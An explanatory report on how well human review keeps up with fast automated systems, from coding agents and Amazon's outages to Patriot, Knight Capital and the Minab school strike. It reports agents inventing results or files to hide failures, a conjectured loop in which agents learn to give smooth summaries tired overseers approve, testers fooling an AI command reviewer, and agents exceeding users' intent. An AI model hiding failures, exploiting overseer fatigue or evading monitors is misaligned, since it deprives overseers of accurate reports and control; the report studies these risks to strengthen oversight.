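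Reviewers may also have less time to concentrate. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the monitoring company ActivTrak's analysis of 164,000 workers. After people adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled, and their uninterrupted work time fell by 9%. These workers weren't all programmers, and the figures don't cover code review separately.

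The evidence on defects is more direct but partly out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) collects several studies. In one, about 40% of the programs that an early version of GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks contained exploitable flaws. In another, at least 62% of some 331,000 programs written by nine models were vulnerable. Those rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. A third finding may stay relevant longer because it concerns people. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

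Programmers rely on automatic tests, which catch some defects. But Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment in which code that had passed its tests was often still unfit for use. A team that reads less code and runs more tests therefore risks missing defects that the tests don't cover.

Amazon is the best-known company to have restored approval steps, although accounts of what it did conflict. On 2 March 2026 its shopping site showed customers wrong delivery times, and on 5 March a second failure kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon lost 120,000 orders in the first incident and 6.3 million in the second, according to NDTV, which cited internal documents seen by Business Insider.

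The Financial Times reported that AI was partly to blame. According to Roytburg's summary, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss it. A copy of the newspaper's report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, adds that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

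Amazon calls that false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also denied having any rule about senior sign-off.

There is better evidence for a different measure. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 critical systems that required engineers to document their changes and get additional approvals. NDTV reports that each change needed two reviewers. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Both accounts can be largely right, because Amazon's denial concerns special rules for engineers who use AI, whereas the reset covered changes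 to these systems whether a person or an AI wrote them.

The episode is better evidence for approval steps in general than for the claim that AI-written code got past its reviewers. According to Amazon's internal documents, as reported by NDTV, the larger outage was caused by a change that someone deployed without formal approval. In the incident that did involve AI, a person carried out the bad advice. To learn whether the reset worked, Amazon would have to compare failures in the 335 systems with failures in similar systems that the reset didn't cover.

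### How overseeing agents could wear down the overseer

Extra reviewers help only if they can still judge the code. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Their position paper brings together other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

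The argument is that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and today's interfaces present this material in a form that suits the agent's processing rather than the reader's understanding. People respond by taking shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

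The damage builds up over time because someone who hands work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or learn the subject. Experts lose practice, and beginners may never acquire the skill. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation, except that an agent's overseer faces a new multi-step plan each time instead of one familiar industrial process.

Mitchell and colleagues then suggest that training could make the problem worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve of their work. An agent might describe its plan in a full report that mentions the risks, or in a short, confident summary that doesn't. Alert reviewers might approve 90% of the full reports but only 70% of the summaries, because they send back anything vague. Tired reviewers might approve 85% of the reports and 98% of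 the summaries. Training on the alert reviewers' decisions would favour full reports, while using the tired reviewers' decisions would favour summaries, which would make the next round of reviewers even less attentive.

This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever a team uses approval as a proxy for careful approval, which is harder to count. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't show that any company trains agents on permission clicks. Some parts of their argument have much stronger support than others.

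| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People accept wrong advice from machines | Measured | Experiments with many kinds of decision aid |
| Developers use shortcuts to check coding agents | Observed | Research with experienced developers |
| Long use of AI weakens thinking and skill | Partly measured | Studies of other AI use, including early findings on brain activity during essay writing |
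| Overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of the ability to oversee them | Inferred | The three claims above, plus developers' own accounts |
| Users prefer AI models that flatter them | Measured | Comparisons with less flattering models |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Conjectured | Analogy with flattery |
| Agents hide failures from users | Measured in tests | Agents invented results or files when they couldn't do a task |
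| Agents learn which failures a particular overseer will miss | Conjectured | Extension of those tests |

Anthropic's results with planted commands are relevant to the argument but don't settle it, because the fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions and could be tiredness that a night's sleep would cure. To test for lasting loss, researchers would have to follow the same programmers for months and measure how well they find errors without help.

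Some of the proposed remedies are for the developers who design agents, and others are for the organisations that use them. Developers could make users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or let them choose whether to see it. At a risky moment, the agent could ask the user what assumption an approval depends on, or offer several options instead of one to accept or refuse. It could also ask for approval less often by finishing a logical unit of work and presenting it as a whole, with automated checks for whatever needs no judgement.

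Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could separate the person who checks the output from the person who benefits from its approval, and drop targets that reward volume. They could also monitor the overseers. Attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if they don't get longer as the work gets more complicated. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, would test attention directly, and a reviewer who missed several could take a break or retrain. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose checking whether an agent's style becomes smoother and more confident as its overseer tires, which would be an early sign of the training loop.

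Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to look diligent, for instance by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it. Users tend to dislike designs that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues adapted most of the remedies from research on how people think and how they work with machines, and do not test the remedies on coding agents.

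One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are small and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more often than beginners, which suggests that people do adapt somewhat, but it is unclear whether they are adapting as fast as agents improve.

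Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. But they point out that a tired person doesn't read explanations closely, an explanation can be wrong, and no interface can fix an overlong shift or an unqualified reviewer.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that people will always want conflicting things from flexible tools. They argue that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight either, because users often prefer the smooth answers that weaken it. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, so human ratings do less to correct mistakes. But that trend also counts against the feedback loop they describe, because careless human approvals would then affect training less.

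### Where machines can do the checking

Automating the checks seems sensible if Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven and its classifier caught nearly nine in ten. How far that works depends on whether anyone can define a correct result exactly.

Mathematicians can use a computer to check a proof that would take a person years to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. At 400 lines an hour, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to read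 it. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do so because nobody had to trust Claude or read all 17 million lines. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that the checking depends on the correctness of only a small part of the program, the "kernel", and that other programs can check an exported proof independently. People still have to read the statement at the end to make sure it matches what Riemann conjectured. Mathematicians had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added it to Lean's shared library, so experts could examine it before anyone had a proof to defend.

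Even a flawless check is useless if it checks the wrong statement. In May 2025, González, a newcomer to Lean's online forum, announced in *MENTA v6* (2025) a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to another mathematical statement, and said that Lean had verified the equivalence with no gaps. Five minutes later, a reader quoted a line from the file that was labeled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Lean can correctly verify reasoning about a placeholder, but a person had to notice that the file contained one.

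Most software has no statement of correctness as complete as a theorem, so companies often use one AI model to check another. Ghanem shows why that can disappoint. If a builder makes a mistake with probability b and a checker misses it with probability t, and both vary with the task, the share of tasks in which a mistake gets through is

average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

The covariance measures how much the model and its checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose the model errs on 10% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of errors. If the failures are unrelated, 2% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. Now suppose neither fails on the easy half of the tasks, but on the hard half the model errs 20% of the time and the checker misses 40% of errors. The averages are the same, but 4% of tasks now end with an undetected mistake.

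Two models trained on similar code are likely to fail on the same problems, even if different companies sell them. Ghanem cites work which found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve, and two 2026 experiments in which coding agents often failed on the same cases. He stresses that nobody has yet measured this overlap across building, defending and testing software together. People share blind spots too. Formal proofs and other rule-based tools avoid the problem, but only for the kinds of fault somebody has specified.

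A user's purpose is hard to specify. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it correctly identified the danger, such as an irreversible deletion, but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean the copies on their own computer or the ones the whole team shares.

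A stricter rule doesn't solve this. When the engineers gave the classifier only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that people had plainly asked for. Whether deleting a branch is a mistake depends on what the user meant, and sometimes the user hasn't decided. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and that it can't be relied on to catch an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

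Ghanem concludes that people must keep three jobs, however good automated checkers become: deciding what the system should do, answering for the result, and stopping the system when its internal checks may have failed. For example, a bank could prove that its fraud software blocks exactly the payments its rules describe. But a rule that stops more thieves may also cause more customers to lose their houses, and somebody at the bank has to decide how many lost houses are acceptable.

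## Three failures examined: Patriot in 2003, Knight Capital in 2012 and Minab in 2026

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Nobody could undo these failures afterward. Speed is an obvious possible cause in all three cases, but how much it mattered depends on how long people had to step in, what they knew, and whether they would have acted differently with more time.

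### A nuclear-war mode in crowded airspace

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, before the Army put it into service. An engineer at the main contractor once told him that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer ran the defense with almost no human help. Hawley considers this reasonable for the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when people would accept nearly any risk.

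Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the system is much more likely to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence the computer's choices short of halting an attack. Early studies, including some of Hawley's, suggested that this mode was too brittle to use against ordinary aircraft. When the Army put Patriot into service in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

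In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to approve each step of the defence. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and says the Army left the war overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what research about people and automation meant for air defence. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with the automatic mode, but "got nowhere". The Army went on to shorten training and staff its crews with less experienced soldiers. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

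US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the main fighting in 2003. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, records that nine of these were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

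Two in 11 is 18%, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out the friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries unharmed. How each mistake happened is more informative than the rate.

The rules allowed the crew that shot down the Tornado to fire in self-defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence later said they had about one minute for review. It also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held their fire, because its flight path was changing. A little more time would therefore probably have saved the Tornado, if the crew had been willing to use it. But Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed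 the wrong identification.

### How the "second look" misfired

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to keep the automatic mode but have a chance to check each target before the system fired. Some units therefore left the computer in automatic and put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley describes this as an attempt to get a "second look".

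Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and when the interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, it detected the F/A-18 instead.

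People were in the loop while the launchers were on standby. The order to get ready put people back on the loop, and they had only the interceptor's flight time to abort it. The wording of the order did not make this clear.

A few more minutes before the order might have exposed the false track. Extra time after the order would have helped little, because the director thought nobody had fired yet. Hawley doubts that even the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. A separate command to fire, which nobody could confuse with an order to prepare, would have been more useful. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement.

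### What the investigators blamed

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board also criticised the Army for a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and for training that rewarded memorised drills over critical thinking. It said Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

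In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory traced the problem to decisions made years earlier, when designers automated every function they could and left people to supervise the resulting system. Crews then came to rely too much on the machine, a case of automation bias. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

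Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because he had predicted trouble and the Army had ignored him. But he wrote his warning 11 years before the accidents, and he reports that a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the warning had "predicted everything that happened".

The Air Force's immediate response shows that slowing a system down can be dangerous. It barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

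The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's identifications. But as of 2017, training courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

### The Navy's approach to similar automation

The Navy's Aegis system can do nearly everything Patriot can. Each can identify a radar contact by itself, recommend an attack for a person to carry out, or fire unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the Army and Navy developed different habits for operating such similar systems.

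On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty, and told them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that didn't respond. Unlike Army crews, who learned to trust the machine, Navy crews learned that the decision was theirs.

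This is good evidence that an organisation can choose how much its people depend on a machine, but much weaker evidence that the Navy's choice is safer. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, killed 290 people by mistake, while the Patriot accidents killed three. Both services have had too few accidents for anyone to calculate which approach has the lower error rate.

The 1991 manual also required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct friendly response came. It had just explained that faulty equipment could cause such silence. A sailor with ten minutes could act on the Navy's scepticism about its equipment by looking for more evidence, but one with only a minute had to treat the silence as hostile.

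### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In October 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published an order explaining how the firm's trading system had failed on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old function called Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the code but didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

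In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July, 29 days before it opened on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody checked it.

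When the market opened at 9.30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading. In about 45 minutes, the router processed 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

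Nobody could have reviewed those trades one by one. Staff were still supervising the system as a whole, and senior people saw large positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display account limits and fell behind in heavy trading. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

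Knight also had no adequate written procedure for such an emergency, so technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened. From about 8.01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If they had, they would probably have had enough time to find the one server with the wrong code.

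The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so investigating for longer with the router running would only have increased it. If the loss had grown steadily, switching the router off after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million, and the technicians could then have searched for as long as they needed.

It is less clear that a longer preparation period would have helped. Twenty-nine days is a short time for changing software that trades billions of dollars of shares, and a hurried technician is more likely to miss a server. But the exchange had proposed the programme in October 2011, so it was no surprise. The SEC's findings concern missing controls, not the deadline, and a colleague could have compared the code on eight servers in minutes. Knight had also had nine years to delete Power Peg.

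The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. By then investors had rescued the firm with $400 million, and it had merged with a rival, Getco.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school on the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran.

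Those two countries' forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that senior US officials told reporters Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The software can cut planning time from hours or days to minutes.

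On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The most detailed official findings so far come from a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. The mission judged American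 forces reckless rather than merely negligent, because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had neither updated their databases nor confirmed what the building was.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. Its report isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. President Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us."

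### Competing explanations for Minab

A Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, gives the fullest explanation of the bad data. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

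The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall had gone up. In that case, reviewers had a picture that showed the separation and either missed it or didn't understand what it meant. Newer pictures might not have helped unless someone had compared them with older ones.

Another account puts more weight on haste. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the claims of three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets, and analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. This is the most direct evidence that speed contributed to the strike, but it comes from anonymous sources,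 and the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm or refute it.

The two explanations are compatible. The missing link between the tools explains why the database never received the analyst's note, and the ignored warnings explain why nobody checked an entry that the software had marked as old.

A third explanation is that people, not AI, made the mistake. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which people select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military compiled its list of such targets over decades, and its lawyers reviewed it. The officials argue that software would have been less likely to make this error, because it can take in far more information, and even an ordinary internet search could have found the school.

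They may be right about what AI could do, but Maven was already in use that day and the missile still hit the school. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

Maven's part in the strike is still unclear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, which scanned and summarised documents, while Maven could suggest targets and help rank them. Maven could have suggested a building that people had wrongly listed years before. In that case, the software may have made it easier to act on their error faster than anyone could check the list.

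Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

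### Whether reviewers had time to find the school

Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they did not claim to know what happened in this case. If that review did happen, the reviewers had far longer for their final check than the minute Patriot's operators had.

Eleven teams working round the clock for two days could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, which seems feasible for a major military command. But the number of reviewers and the time they spent on the school are unknown.

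Even a few minutes might have been enough for an internet search, but extra time would not have helped reviewers who only checked the target against its database entry, because the entry was wrong. Earlier reviews of the building suggest this, since they took place over several years and none corrected the error. More time would probably have saved the school only if reviewers had used it to follow up the warning about old intelligence.

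US doctrine includes an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started it for this strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that introduced AI into targeting, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

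The Pentagon has since turned to more automation, announcing an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report. Some targeting experts hope software will compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. Such a check might well have found the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the software had already shown people a warning that the intelligence was old, and they went ahead anyway. A new alert would need a rule requiring someone to resolve it before the target can stay on the list. No such change to US procedure has become public.

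### What is known about the dead

The numbers differ partly because sources count different groups of people. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts people killed in the school and in an adjacent pharmacy. It tried to identify each victim by name and reconstructed family trees to link brothers and sisters. Türk (2026) called the total in *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* "reported", which suggests his office had not made its own count.

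| Number killed | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 157, with at least 95 wounded | Airwars' own research | Airwars |
| More than 150, including about 120 schoolchildren | Iranian officials | Geo News |
| 168, most of them children | Iranian state media | AP |
| 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media | The New Arab |
| At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 | UN and Iranian officials | Livingstone |
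| At least 156 | The UN mission's total of 178 for two strikes, minus 22 killed in the city of Lamerd | Calculated from AP |

The New Arab's figure adds up to 182, possibly because the outlet took a total of 168 to be the number of children. The figure of 156 for the school, calculated from the UN mission's figures, may be too low. Geo News describes the 22 people in Lamerd as killed and injured, and if some of them survived, the mission's figure for the school would be higher. The evidence supports a death toll of more than 150, most of them children, but not an exact number.

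AP (2026) reported in July that nobody had established how many munitions hit the school or compiled a complete list of the dead. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and has interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had released none by mid-September. The findings could show whether anyone vetted the target, who saw the warnings about old intelligence and whether Maven recommended the building.

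### Different causes and different prices for delay

The table separates the causes. The entries for Minab are provisional, because they rest largely on anonymous sources.

| Cause | Patriot | Knight Capital | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating speed | Major: about a minute to judge the Tornado | Major: about 1,500 trades a second | Probably a contributor: more than 1,000 targets in a day and reported haste |
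| Fielding speed | Minor: in service for 19 years | Possible contributor: 29 days from approval to launch | No clear role: the wrong entry was years old |
| Training and procedures | Major: short courses and unquestioning trust | Major: no second check and no adequate emergency plan | Probably major: optional vetting and few specialists |
| Bad or missing information | Major: false and misclassified radar tracks | Major: unread emails and a lagging monitor | Major: an outdated database and an analyst's note that never reached it |

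Slower fielding would have done little to prevent the Patriot failure, since the Army had 19 years to learn how the system went wrong and ignored much of what it learned. At Knight, more preparation time might have prevented the mistake, but a second technician would have been a cheaper and more reliable safeguard. In Minab, the outdated entry was dangerous at any speed, and the rush to begin the campaign probably removed the last good chance to correct it.

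The consequences of waiting also differ between the cases. A Patriot crew that holds its fire for another minute may save a friendly aircraft or let a real missile through. If Knight had switched off its router, it would have lost some business and annoyed customers, which was trivial compared with losing $10 million a minute. The school in Minab was a fixed building. Commanders who wanted to surprise the base next door had a reason not to postpone the whole attack, but they could have taken one doubtful building off the first day's list and struck the other targets on time.

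## When a system can be made to wait for a person, and when it cannot

The commanders who planned the strike at Minab could have put off their decision, but a crew defending a camp against rockets has to decide before the rockets land.

### Where waiting defeats the purpose

Suppose an enemy fires a rocket at the camp from six kilometres away, and it travels at 300 metres a second. It arrives in 20 seconds. If the radar takes five seconds to confirm the track and the interceptor takes 12 to reach the rocket, the crew has three seconds to decide. In general,

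review window = time to impact − time to detect − time for the response to work

When a system must act before a person has time to decide, no regulation can put a person in the loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, gives the examples of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying anti-tank rockets within milliseconds.

Emergency braking is similar. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the brakes have to come on within about 0.6 seconds to stop the car in time. Drivers in the driving studies took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over, and the car would travel 38 metres in that time before they began to brake.

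In cyber defence, attackers can leave too little time to wait for a person. An opinion article that The Cipher Brief published in May 2026 cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after someone discloses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection was an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. These averages describe the first attack anywhere, on flaws that attackers did exploit, so a particular company usually has longer, though it can't know in advance whether it will.

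### The case for acting without approval

The Cipher Brief's article argues that AI can nearly eliminate the time spent observing and orienting, but that "the cycle runs at human speed" as long as a person makes the decision. An opponent who lets the machine decide does not have this limit.

Say a program finds a flaw and writes a patch in ten minutes, a person takes six hours to review it, and installation takes five minutes. The whole cycle takes 375 minutes. Without the review it would take 15, making it 25 times faster. Better software can't close that gap, because even a patch written instantly would still have to wait six hours for the review. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue for review but not the review itself.

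The time saved by not waiting for a person depends on how much of the cycle the person's decision takes up. In Horowitz's example of hunting mobile missile launchers, removing that decision saved only 7% of the time, because the search and the missile's flight took up the rest. The argument therefore suits software better than weapons that have to travel, so the article starts with cyber defence.

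According to the article, a thorough check can use up most of the time the machine saved, and reviewers under pressure turn to rubber-stamping, which is slower than full automation and no safer.

In an example that doesn't involve AI, ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign staff, the company hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were entering.

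Some checks take much less effort than redoing the work, though. A reviewer could have looked up the school in Minab without repeating any of the analysis that put the building on a list. The article itself accepts that people catch obvious errors that AI is bad at recognising, but says these errors are becoming rarer.

The article argues that armed forces should either make human review real, by slowing the system or narrowing its job, or admit that the machine decides and hold the people who built and authorised it responsible. It doesn't call for autonomy everywhere, and it acknowledges that nobody yet has the test evidence to justify trusting most of the autonomous systems that armed forces are fielding or considering. This lack of evidence matters most for lethal strikes, where a mistake is permanent.

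### Questions that sort the cases

Waiting for a person is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than the harm the delay causes:

(e₀ − e₁) × H × n > D

Here e₀ is the chance that the machine is wrong when it acts alone, and e₁ is the chance that the action is still wrong after a person reviews it. H is the lasting harm from one wrong action, n is the number of places the mistake reaches before someone stops it, and D is the harm from waiting. Nobody can fill in these values exactly for a war, but a designer or commander can ask about each one.

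Anyone estimating D should ask whether physics or policy sets the window. Physics sets it when a rocket is falling or a child is in the road, and policy sets it when someone on the same side has chosen a deadline, such as 1,000 targets on the first day. People can lengthen a policy window by changing the deadline, and engineers can sometimes lengthen a physical one. If a better radar confirmed the rocket three seconds sooner, the crew would have six seconds instead of three.

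H depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The Cipher Brief's article separates reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that spread. n measures this spread. A wrong decision about one payment hurts one customer, but a wrong rule in the fraud software hurts everyone it applies to.

The error rates can only be measured by testing the system in the conditions where it will be used. Patriot's automatic mode had a good record against ballistic missiles before it misidentified aircraft in crowded airspace. The reviewers need testing too, because if they miss nearly every error, the error rate with review (e₁) is almost as high as the rate without it (e₀), and waiting for them achieves little.

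| | Intercepting a rocket | Installing a software patch | Striking a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the window? | Physics, often within seconds | Attackers, within hours or days | Usually policy, since the building stays put |
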